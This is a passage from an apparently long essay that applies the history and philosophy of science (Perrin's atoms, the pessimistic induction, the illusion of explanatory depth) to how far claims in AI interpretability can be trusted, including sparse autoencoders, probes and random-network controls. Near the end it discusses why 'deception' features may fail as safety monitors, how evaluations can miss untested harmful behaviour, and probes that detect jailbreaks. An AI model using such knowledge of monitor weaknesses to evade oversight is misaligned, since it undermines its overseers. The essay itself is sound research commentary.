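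Shiffrin and colleagues observe that a planet's deviation from its predicted orbit can be attributed to noise, an unseen body or a flaw in the theory of gravity. Each has been the right answer at some point. But predictions of unseen planets have a poor record. Batygin and colleagues, who were themselves arguing for a ninth planet, count Neptune as the only planet in the solar system discovered this way. W. H. Pickering alone predicted seven others between 1909 and 1932. An added assumption such as an unseen planet therefore deserves some suspicion until it passes an independent test, but it can also be the best available guide to where to look.

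### Why scientists were right to accept atoms

Around 1900, several eminent scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, still doubted that atoms existed. Within about a decade, most of them had good reason to change their minds and had done so.

Chemists could tell that an oxygen atom weighs about 16 times as much as a hydrogen atom, but not what either one weighs. For that they needed Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Physicists had used the behaviour of gases to estimate that N was between 4 × 10²³ and 12 × 10²³. Their calculations assumed that gases consist of colliding molecules, so someone who doubted that molecules existed did not have to accept the estimates. Perrin thought people would be convinced only if "entirely different paths" led to the same value.

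One of his paths started from the fact that air gets thinner with height. Gravity pulls molecules down while their motion spreads them out, and heavier molecules stay closer to the ground. If visible grains in water behave in the same way, the number n in a given volume at height h is

n = n₀ e^(−Nmgh/RT),

where n₀ is the number at the bottom, m is the mass of one grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the constant in the gas laws and T is the temperature. Nobody can weigh a single molecule on a balance, but Perrin could work out m for his grains and count them at different heights, which left N as the only unknown.

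Another path was the jiggling itself. Einstein had calculated in 1905 that in a time t a grain of radius a should wander a distance x in any one direction such that, on average,

x² = RTt/(3πηaN),

where η is the viscosity of the liquid. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed rubber grains and found that they moved almost three times as far as this formula allowed. French physicists readily concluded that Einstein had made some unjustified assumption. But Henri had only estimated the size of his grains. Perrin could prepare grains of accurately known size, and when one of his students repeated the measurement with them, the formula held. Nobody identified what had gone wrong in Henri's experiment.

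The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* (1926) gives the results of Perrin's three methods as 6.82, 6.88 and 6.5 × 10²³, the last from the rotation of grains. They agree well with one another, but all are between 8 and 14 per cent above the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. All three methods relied on Perrin's grains, so they could have shared an error. His wider comparison of thirteen ways of finding N from different phenomena, including the blue of the sky and radioactivity, was therefore more persuasive. According to *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, these gave values between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. *100 years of Einstein's theory of Brownian motion* credits this agreement, more than any single set of experiments, with silencing the critics.

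If matter were continuous, Avogadro's number would not be the number of anything, and there would be no reason to expect experiments on such different phenomena to give the same value for it. Perrin also confirmed the prediction of Einstein's equation for Brownian motion that the typical distance a suspended particle moves grows with the square root of time. Because Einstein had derived the equation by assuming molecular impacts, this made it harder to dismiss the agreement as one constant appearing in many equations.

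Nearly all of the warning signs were absent by then. The atomic hypothesis had passed tests it could have failed, and Perrin had checked the size of his grains instead of estimating it. His case did not depend on the practical success of chemistry. When Henri's result disagreed with the theory, Perrin's group repeated the measurement, although they left the disagreement unexplained. The sceptics did not just disappear from the literature. Ostwald announced in a textbook that he now had experimental evidence for the "grained nature of matter", and Perrin, in a passage quoted in *Albert Einstein*, called his opponents' doubts "both legitimate and undeniably useful". Perrin also worded his conclusion carefully, writing in 1913 that the agreement gave the molecule's existence "a probability bordering on certainty". The one warning sign had been his use of a gas law for visible grains, and he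 had removed it by testing whether the law applied.

Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem never accepted atoms. A field can be justified in closing a question without persuading everyone.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Warning signs are easy to find in a story whose ending we know. Before President Nixon travelled to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and to underestimate those they had given to events they believed had not. Trout reports that after three to six months, 84 per cent of them showed this bias.

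The best protection against hindsight is to ask what people could have read or tested at the time. A reader in 1954 could have questioned Palmer's choice of stain. General relativity did not exist in 1859, so it would be unfair to blame Le Verrier for not thinking of it.

Selection bias is a separate problem, and careful reading of old papers does not solve it. People study ulcers, the ether and early neural networks because the field was wrong in each case. A sign that appears in all three cases may be just as common when fields are right, and then it would be useless as a warning. To find out, someone would have to collect cases where a field considered a question settled, whether or not it was right, and count the signs in each. The collection would have to include cases that have received little attention.

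Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 closures are wrong, and that a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 40 per cent of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Sign absent | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 48 closures with the sign, 16 are wrong, so seeing it raises the chance of error from one in five to one in three. That is a good reason to run another test, but the field is still twice as likely to be right as wrong. Not seeing the sign lowers the chance of error to about 8 per cent. If the sign also appeared in 80 per cent of the right closures, seeing it would leave the chance of error at one in five. Someone who had studied only the wrong closures could not tell these two situations apart.

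A second warning sign adds evidence only if it does not always appear with the first. At the rates in the table, a second sign would raise the chance of error to one half if it were independent of the first among both right and wrong closures. But the seven signs are probably not independent. For example, a field that has run no discriminating test is likely to lean on its practical successes, so treating those two signs as separate evidence would exaggerate the risk. Nobody has reliable figures for the real rates, so adding up the signs to get a score would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

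### Why feeling that one understands is weak evidence

People inside a field usually also go on their feeling that the explanation makes sense. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how far such a feeling can be trusted. They first taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they next had to write step-by-step explanations of four of these, with causes linking the steps. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation.

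Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that participants re-rated their original understanding after each of these stages and the ratings fell sharply. Many were surprised at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or of procedures, such as how to cook pasta, so modesty after a hard test doesn't fully explain the effect. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three studies with 607 people.

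Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand things. People may mistake what they can see in an object for what they remember about it, or learn what a part is for and assume they know how it works. They also seldom have to explain anything in full, so they rarely discover the gaps in their knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Cardiologists who could suppress extra heartbeats were at risk of a similar confusion.

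Trout argues that the feeling that an explanation is right does harm because people who have it stop looking for alternatives. He thinks the feeling comes largely from hindsight and overconfidence, which would make it a poor guide to truth. He cites an experiment in which people gave odds of 100 to 1 that their answers were correct and were right only 73 per cent of the time. Ylikoski points out that other psychologists have criticised this research on general overconfidence. He thinks Rozenblit and Keil's experiments are firmer evidence, because they measure overconfidence about explanations specifically and do not depend on the disputed methods.

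Those experiments tested ordinary people on household objects, and scientists might do better. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether scientists generally suffer from such illusions, since they can treat every explanation as provisional and use formal models to expose gaps. Ylikoski still expects them to be vulnerable. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could compare their answers with an expert's, but scientists working on unsolved problems have no expert answer to consult. They also rely on colleagues in other specialities, whose understanding they cannot easily judge.

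The feeling that an explanation is satisfactory also accompanies true theories, and Darwin found natural selection very satisfactory. But because the feeling comes with nearly every explanation people accept, right or wrong, it can hardly change the odds, by the arithmetic of the table. Writing the explanation out step by step is more informative, because it can show people where their understanding runs out. Ptolemy could have explained in detail how the sun goes round the earth, though, so even a complete account can be wrong.

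## Whether past errors count against present claims

For about 1,400 years, people successfully used Ptolemy's astronomy to predict where the planets would appear, although it wrongly had them and the Sun circling the Earth. Many other theories succeeded for a long time and then turned out to be false, and some people conclude that today's successful theories are probably false too. This argument is called the pessimistic induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes an 1893 version by the novelist Leo Tolstoy, who thought it needed "no great boldness" to predict that later generations would see some of his century's science much as his own saw medieval scholasticism. If the argument is sound, a reader can doubt a new account of how a language model works without finding any fault in it.

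### Laudan's list

The modern debate starts from *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981), which argues against scientific realism, the view that successful theories in mature sciences are at least approximately true. Realists mainly rely on the no-miracles argument, that it would be a miracle if a theory predicted so much correctly without being roughly right about what lies behind the observations. Laudan replied with a list of twelve once-successful theories that relied on things that, as far as we now know, don't exist. These things included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things were supposed to release), caloric (a fluid of heat) and the ether. He guessed that for every successful theory that we still think describes real things, one could find "half a dozen" once-successful theories that did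 not.

People usually state the pessimistic induction like this:

1. Many past theories were successful.
2. Most of them were false.
3. Present theories are successful in the same way.
4. So present theories are probably false.

Laudan argued that success is no warrant for truth, but he did not draw the fourth conclusion. Saatsi (2005) points out in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* that Laudan's claim could hold even if all our current theories were true. To reach the fourth conclusion, one must also assume that present theories don't differ from past ones in any way that matters, and that we have no better sign of truth than success. But the fourth conclusion is what people have in mind when they say that scientists have been wrong before.

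### How good the record is

Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had explained a wide range of things and some of its predictions had come true. This standard is low enough to include the theory of humours, which hardly belongs beside modern chemistry. Worrall sets a higher one in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, where he defines a field as mature once its accepted theory correctly predicts a new kind of phenomenon, instead of only accommodating what people already knew. His example is Fresnel's theory of light as a wave in the ether. Siméon Poisson worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the centre of the shadow of a small disc should be as bright as if the disc weren't there. Most of Fresnel's colleagues thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the bright spot.

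Few of Laudan's theories did anything comparable. Only four of the twelve (caloric, phlogiston and the two ethers, for light and for electromagnetism) appear in the philosopher Timothy Lyons's 2002 list of false theories that led to impressive predictions. However, Lyons and others have added better examples, such as Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, which correctly predicted the spectral lines of ionised helium. The record falls well short of six to one, but it still includes theories that met a high standard and were wrong about something central.

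These examples are not a random sample. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 things called theories, picked 40 at random, and found that scientists had abandoned only 15 per cent of them and still accepted 72 per cent. This is only weak support for optimism about current theories, because those accepted today may include some that scientists will later abandon.

Ludwig Fahrbach has a better argument from numbers. Scientific output has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so about 95 per cent of it dates from the last 65 to 85 years. Laudan's examples all come from the other 5 per cent, and Fahrbach says that hardly any of the best theories of recent decades have been rejected. Brad Wray answers that a scientist in 1950 could have said the same about the period since 1890, and one in 1890 about the period since 1830. At any time in a growing field, most theories are recent and have had little time to fail.

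### What survives when a theory falls

The second premise counts a theory as false if its central claim was false, but much of a theory can outlive that claim. Fresnel calculated how much light a transparent surface reflects. For light polarised in one of two directions,

R/I = tan(i − r)/tan(i + r),

where I and R are the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected waves, and i and r are the angles that the incoming and refracted beams make with a line perpendicular to the surface. When i and r add up to 90 degrees, the denominator becomes infinite and the surface reflects none of this light. On water this happens at about 53 degrees. Fresnel thought that the amplitudes measured how far the ether moved. In Maxwell's theory, without a material ether, they measure the strength of a field, but the equation is the same.

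In 1989, Worrall introduced structural realism, the view that we should trust a successful theory's account of the structure of the world, which its equations express, but not its account of the things that have this structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he wanted "the best of both worlds", which meant accepting both that the success of science is no miracle and that its theories keep being replaced.

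The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that we can identify the surviving parts of a theory only afterwards. Maxwell insisted that energy on its way between two bodies must reside in a material medium. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of the effects of heat without a fluid that pushes particles apart. Each thought his theory could not do without the part that later failed. Stanford argues that if they could not tell which parts of their theories were safe, we should not trust ourselves to tell which parts of ours are. He also doubts that a surviving equation always reveals structure. Francis Galton's law of inheritance, which gave parents a half share in a child's make-up, grandparents a quarter and so on, still predicts averages in some populations, but geneticists no longer think that inheritance works by such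 shares.

Stanford is right that scientists have often misjudged this, but they could sometimes have done better, as Poincaré did with the ether. Peter Vickers has since proposed a test that physicists of the time could have used. If a claim helps produce a prediction only because it implies a weaker claim that would be enough on its own, the prediction supports only the weaker claim. Fresnel needed something that vibrates at right angles to the beam, but it did not have to be a material substance. Applying the test takes imagination, because someone has to think of the weaker claim and believe it makes sense, and Maxwell did not believe this one did.

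### Base rates and turnover

Even with a perfect record of past failures, it could be a mistake to infer that present theories are false. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Most positive results are wrong because the disease is rare, even though the test is quite good.

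Peter Lewis applied this to Laudan's list in 2001. In his example, 1 theory in 25 is true, four-fifths of true theories succeed, and only one-fifth of false ones do. In a group of 125 theories, that gives:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Unsuccessful | 1 | 96 | 97 |
| Total | 5 | 120 | 125 |

Suppose false theories outnumber true ones by six to one among successful theories, as Laudan guessed, and a true theory is four times as likely to succeed as a false one. Then only one theory in 25 is true. If half of all theories were true instead, 80 per cent of the successful ones would be true. The history of science may therefore show only that true theories used to be rare. It does not show that success is a poor sign of truth.

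This is less comforting than it sounds, because someone deciding whether to believe a successful theory cares about the top row, where only one in seven is true. The realist has to claim that the proportion of true theories has risen from 1 in 25 to more than half, which Worrall finds fanciful. He adds that no sensible realist thinks this way. Realists expect each fundamental theory to be closer to the truth than the one before, even if none is exactly true. Saatsi also objects that nobody can say what belongs in the bottom row. It could include every failed guess by scientists or only those published in a journal, and the proportions depend on the choice.

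Magnus and Callender conclude that the no-miracles argument fails for the same reason as the pessimistic induction. Both require knowing how common true theories are, and anyone who knew that would need neither argument. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. This describes most realists fairly, but it leaves open what makes a theory well established and how often such theories have failed. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, considers any purely probabilistic version of the no-miracles argument unlikely to succeed.

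Marc Lange found another gap in 2002. A company's board of ten might have changed membership 240 times in ten years because one seat changed hands every fortnight while the other nine members stayed. Then 240 of the 250 people who ever served have left, but nine of the present ten are quite secure. Similarly, a few fields with rapid turnover could supply most of the discarded theories in history. Lange argues that predicting the fate of present theories in general requires showing that at most past moments, most of the theories then accepted were false. This is much harder than showing that most theories ever accepted were false. Saatsi replies that the point does not affect Laudan, who made no prediction about which theories scientists would replace. But it does affect anyone who uses a long list of old mistakes to predict new ones.

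Worrall thinks that turnover occurs mostly among fundamental theories. Physicists have repeatedly changed their minds about what light is, but they have accepted since the seventeenth century that its speed is finite. Chemists still hold that a water molecule contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, although their idea of an atom has changed completely. He treats eventual replacement as the default for fundamental theories. Having more evidence than its predecessors does not exempt a current theory, just as a sprint record is not safe because it is faster than the previous ones.

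### Alternatives nobody has thought of

In a 2006 book, Stanford made a different argument that doesn't depend on counting false theories. Scientists often reach a theory by listing the possible explanations, ruling out all but one, and accepting the one that remains. This works only if the right explanation is on the list, and Stanford argues that in the past it often wasn't. Scientists repeatedly went on to accept a theory that the earlier evidence supported just as well, but that nobody had thought of at the time.

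August Weismann, a nineteenth-century biologist, reasoned that because the cells of a body differ so much, the hereditary material that controls them must differ too. He called this conclusion "inevitable" and inferred that different parts of the material go to different cells as the embryo's cells divide. Nearly all our cells actually carry the same genes and differ in which ones are active. That explanation fitted Weismann's observations equally well, but he did not consider it. Physicists who argued for the ether before 1905 had likewise not considered another explanation that fitted their observations equally well.

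One reply is that a new theory may not depart radically from the old one. No one in 1890 had thought of Einstein's theory, but it kept Maxwell's equations, so a physicist who had trusted only the equations would not have had to give anything up. Michael Devitt argues that scientists have become much better at finding out about things they cannot observe directly. Thousands of people also now look for alternatives, whereas Weismann had a handful of colleagues. This helps only if those people are free to pursue unpopular ideas, and Stanford thinks that modern grant committees and peer review make scientists more conservative.

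The best reply limits the argument without refuting it. Some scientific beliefs don't rest on eliminating alternatives from a list that may be incomplete. When Wu counted electrons from cobalt-60, the numbers emitted in the two directions had to be either equal or unequal, so there was no third possibility to overlook. Stanford accepts that his challenge is to beliefs reached by elimination. This limit makes the challenge more useful than a general suspicion of science, because we can check whether a particular claim has the form "nothing else could explain this" and who has tried to think of other explanations.

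### When a claim counts as settled

Vickers thinks that we can identify many claims that will last, and in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) he proposes two criteria for doing so. At least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse. He argues that no claim that met both criteria has ever been overturned. He deliberately leaves out the evidence for the claim because outsiders can seldom judge it. He also thinks that if the evidence had serious weaknesses, someone in such a community would probably have objected.

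The criteria would have excluded the ether, since physicists in 1900 were few and came mostly from Europe and North America. Ulcers are a harder case. By the 1960s a great many doctors in many countries thought that acid was essential, though quite a few also blamed stress and other causes. Nobody asked them whether "acid causes ulcers" was a fact, so we cannot say whether 95 per cent would have agreed. The case also shows how the criteria might fail. Agreement among thousands of people is strong evidence if many of them have tried to prove the claim wrong, but much weaker if nearly all learned it from the same textbooks. Few scientific communities were large and diverse before the twentieth century, so the perfect record Vickers describes is mostly recent, and Wray's objection to Fahrbach applies to it as well.

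### Applying this to a young field

Defenders of current science rely mainly on its maturity, successful new predictions and broad independent agreement. AI research has some of each, but less than physics or chemistry.

Interpretability has made some good predictions, and the hand-built curve detector confirmed one of them. But that prediction came from an account of only one small part of one network. The field has no accepted general theory of how networks represent and process information that has earned trust the way Fresnel's theory of light did, so it is not yet mature by Worrall's definition. This matters less for narrow findings such as "these units detect curves," which are more like the formula for water than a theory of what light is. Such findings have lasted well in older sciences.

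Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, treats our habits of inference as instruments whose reliability we can judge from their past performance. A field as young as interpretability has little past performance to judge. Suppose the number of interpretability papers doubles every two years. Then three-quarters of them are less than four years old, and the fact that few have been refuted is weak evidence that they are right. Developers also keep replacing the models. Retiring a model does not refute claims about it, but it usually ends the testing, so an error can survive because nobody checks. Lange's point could also count against AI. If machine learning replaces its theories more often than other fields do, the record of science as a whole understates how often its theories fail. The wrong explanations of batch normalisation and of why large networks generalise suggest that this might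 be so, although those are hand-picked cases.

Past errors in science count against some safety evaluation results more than others. If a model breaks into a computer network during a test, the evaluators have shown that it can do so under those conditions, and a later theory is unlikely to overturn that. The claim that a model will not do something harmful is much less secure. Evaluators often reach it by elimination, after trying every way they can think of to provoke the behaviour. Stanford's argument applies directly to such claims, because the failure that matters may be one nobody thought to test for.

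Independent agreement is also hard to get. Perrin could compare values of Avogadro's number from thirteen different phenomena. Interpretability researchers can also compare methods, but if those methods share an assumption about what a concept looks like inside a network, their agreement is more like the agreement among Lodge's estimates of the ether's density. Outsiders usually cannot read the weights of the leading commercial models, so much of the evidence about them comes from the companies that built them. No general explanation of how these models work comes near Vickers's threshold of 95 per cent agreement among scientists.

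All this supports starting with less confidence in a new claim about AI than in a new claim of similar scope in chemistry. It does not show that any particular claim is false, and enough good evidence can outweigh low initial confidence. Suppose one reader gives a proposed mechanism a 50 per cent chance of being right, and a more pessimistic reader gives it 20 per cent. The mechanism then passes a test that the right mechanism would pass nine times in ten and a wrong one only once in ten. The first reader's confidence should rise to 90 per cent and the second's to 69 per cent. If it passes a second, independent test of the same quality, they should be at 99 and 95 per cent, and their disagreement about the history of science hardly matters any more. If the two tests had instead been ones that a wrong mechanism was just as likely to pass, the readers should still be at 50 and 20 per cent.

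## Claims to have found the concepts inside a model

The companies that build large language models admit that they do not fully understand them. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". The general question of how these models work is still open, so any premature closure must be in narrower claims. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

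A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers take to represent a concept. Someone who says a feature represents deception is claiming both that the pattern appears when deception is present and not otherwise, and that the model learned the pattern and uses it to produce its output. Most of the usual evidence concerns only the first claim.

### Reading a known concept with a probe

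The older method is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations distinguish basketball players from other athletes. She runs the model on several hundred names and records the activations x₁ to xₙ at the end of each. She then finds weights w₁ to wₙ and b such that

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

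is close to 1 for basketball players and close to 0 for everyone else. The model itself does not change. Finally she tries the probe on new names. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe rates a random basketball player above a random other athlete. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

A high probe score shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but it does not show that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand does not use that number. Probes also find only what researchers already know to look for and have labelled examples of.

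### How a sparse autoencoder works

To list a model's concepts without naming them in advance, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. They had found that single units usually respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The leading explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, and that only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. From the activations x, it computes a long list of numbers z₁ to zₘ, nearly all of them zero, and uses them to rebuild the activations as

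x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + c.

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and c is a constant. There are often 32 or more times as many features as activations. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

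Take a layer with just two units, whose activations on some input are (3, 4), and let c be zero. Suppose that the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. (A strength of 4.95 does slightly better still, because the penalty rewards understatement. Many newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest strengths.)

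But the model might have stored two concepts, one along each axis, that usually occur together in these proportions. The single merged feature would still have the lower loss, because the loss measures how accurately the activations are reconstructed and how few features are active, not what the rest of the model does with the activations.

### What a readable label shows

An autoencoder produces numbered features without names, and there are far too many for people to label. Researchers therefore show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask for a short description to use as the label. They score the label by how well a language model can use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

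A feature's label can mislead even when it looks accurate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B model labelled "mentions of living rooms". It identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Another feature separated Italian things from others with an AUC of 0.989, but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

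The same problem would matter much more with a label such as "deception". The feature might respond to the word "lie", to stories about liars, or to the model's own attempt to mislead someone. A safety monitor has to detect the third, but the other two are common in ordinary text, so the label could score well even if the feature were useless as a monitor.

### Running the method on networks that have learned nothing

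One rival hypothesis is that a feature reflects the text or the network's design rather than anything the model learned. A random-network control tests this by applying the same method to a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. They found that the maps could still look plausible after they randomised the weights.

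Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. For the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a separate control that kept the trained weights but replaced every word with fresh random noise each time it appeared.

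Labels probably fit the features of a random network because the network still treats a given word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for that word, and a label naming the word will be correct. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words each feature responded to. In the trained models this variety increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract, but in the random ones it did not. The label score did not reflect this difference. The researchers do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

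Earlier controls had been more encouraging. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that label scores clearly differed between a trained model and a random one, but their models had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random weights in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. Such an analysis tests many small volumes of brain separately, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 500 false positives. The analysis had not corrected for this.

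*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives its own demonstration using BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights. A probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove many false positives like the salmon result, but it would not remove the probe's result, which was based on real information. The words of a review pass through the random layers in a scrambled but usable form.

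The paper proposes comparing a trained model with many random copies. If B copies are tested, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model)/(B + 1).

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. On 1,000 film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random copies. This doesn't prove that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment, and its advantage grew in the later layers. In a test of whether probes could identify parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

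A third test, which used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in a small Pythia model, produced a more positive result. The model's learned word representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation, and adding random layers on top of them reduced this to 38 per cent. By the final layers, the trained model did significantly better than its random counterparts. Some findings therefore hold up under the control, which separates what the layers have learned from what was already in their input.

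### Testing autoencoders against a known answer

Palmer needed to test his stain on tissue known to contain bacteria, and autoencoders similarly need testing on data whose true directions are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as concepts do in text. Four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent. When all the directions were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9 per cent, so failure is not inevitable. The test also favoured the autoencoders in one respect, because the artificial activations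 were sums of a few directions and real ones may not be.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested real language models, using autoencoders whose directions had to stay near their random starting points. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones.

| | Fully trained | Kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
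| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

However, the "near random" directions could learn more than that phrase suggests, because each could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that began at right angles to a real concept could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it (1 would be a perfect match), whereas two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and reconstruction became much worse. Detection with a single feature still worked as well as before, probably because a few of the 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance. The results are strong evidence that the usual benchmarks are too easy to pass, but weaker evidence that autoencoders learn little, and Korznikov and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

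### Whether features are more useful than simpler methods

If an autoencoder has found a model's real concepts, those concepts should help with practical tasks. In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). They expected a probe that used a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, which might rely on accidental details. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources.

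The ordinary probe achieved an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a single feature did worse. Those using five or more nearly matched the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but transferred less well to new ones, though the team had predicted they would transfer better. The team then gave work on autoencoders a lower priority. That work's one success came from reading the features, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks.

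Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison of methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they picked the best method on one set of examples and tested it on another. Autoencoder probes were the best choice in only 14 tasks, and making them available slightly lowered average performance. The probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

Their study also shows how a weak comparison can make a method look better than it is. Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that combined features from a whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined features in this way, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes did better than ordinary probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when they changed the ordinary probes to make proper use of the whole text too.

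### Different features from the same data

A list of the model's own concepts should not depend on the random numbers that a researcher's software starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those numbers. They matched the features of each pair and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, the autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their features. In a small Pythia model they shared 42 per cent. After nine runs on that model, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features had appeared in no other. Many of the unshared features had convincing labels.

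Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75 per cent of the time on average. Removing features that almost always reappeared caused far more damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many that almost never did. The features that almost never reappeared tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

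Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs lie in roughly the same region of the space of activations. Two surveyors can cover the same field with grids set at different angles, and none of their lines will match. If the same is true here, the region is real, but the individual features in it are not. Starting a new autoencoder from the most stable features of several runs made its features more consistent without making reconstruction noticeably worse.

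The share of stable features depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of features were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 at a time, 56 per cent when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256. The paper also shows that statistics from a single run can predict fairly well which features will recur, so checking stability would take little compute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces part of the instability to a few extremely large activations, which different runs reconstruct using different features.

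A feature that recurs across runs still needs a random-network control. Every run uses the same text, so the feature could come from a regularity in the text rather than from anything the model learned.

### What defenders say

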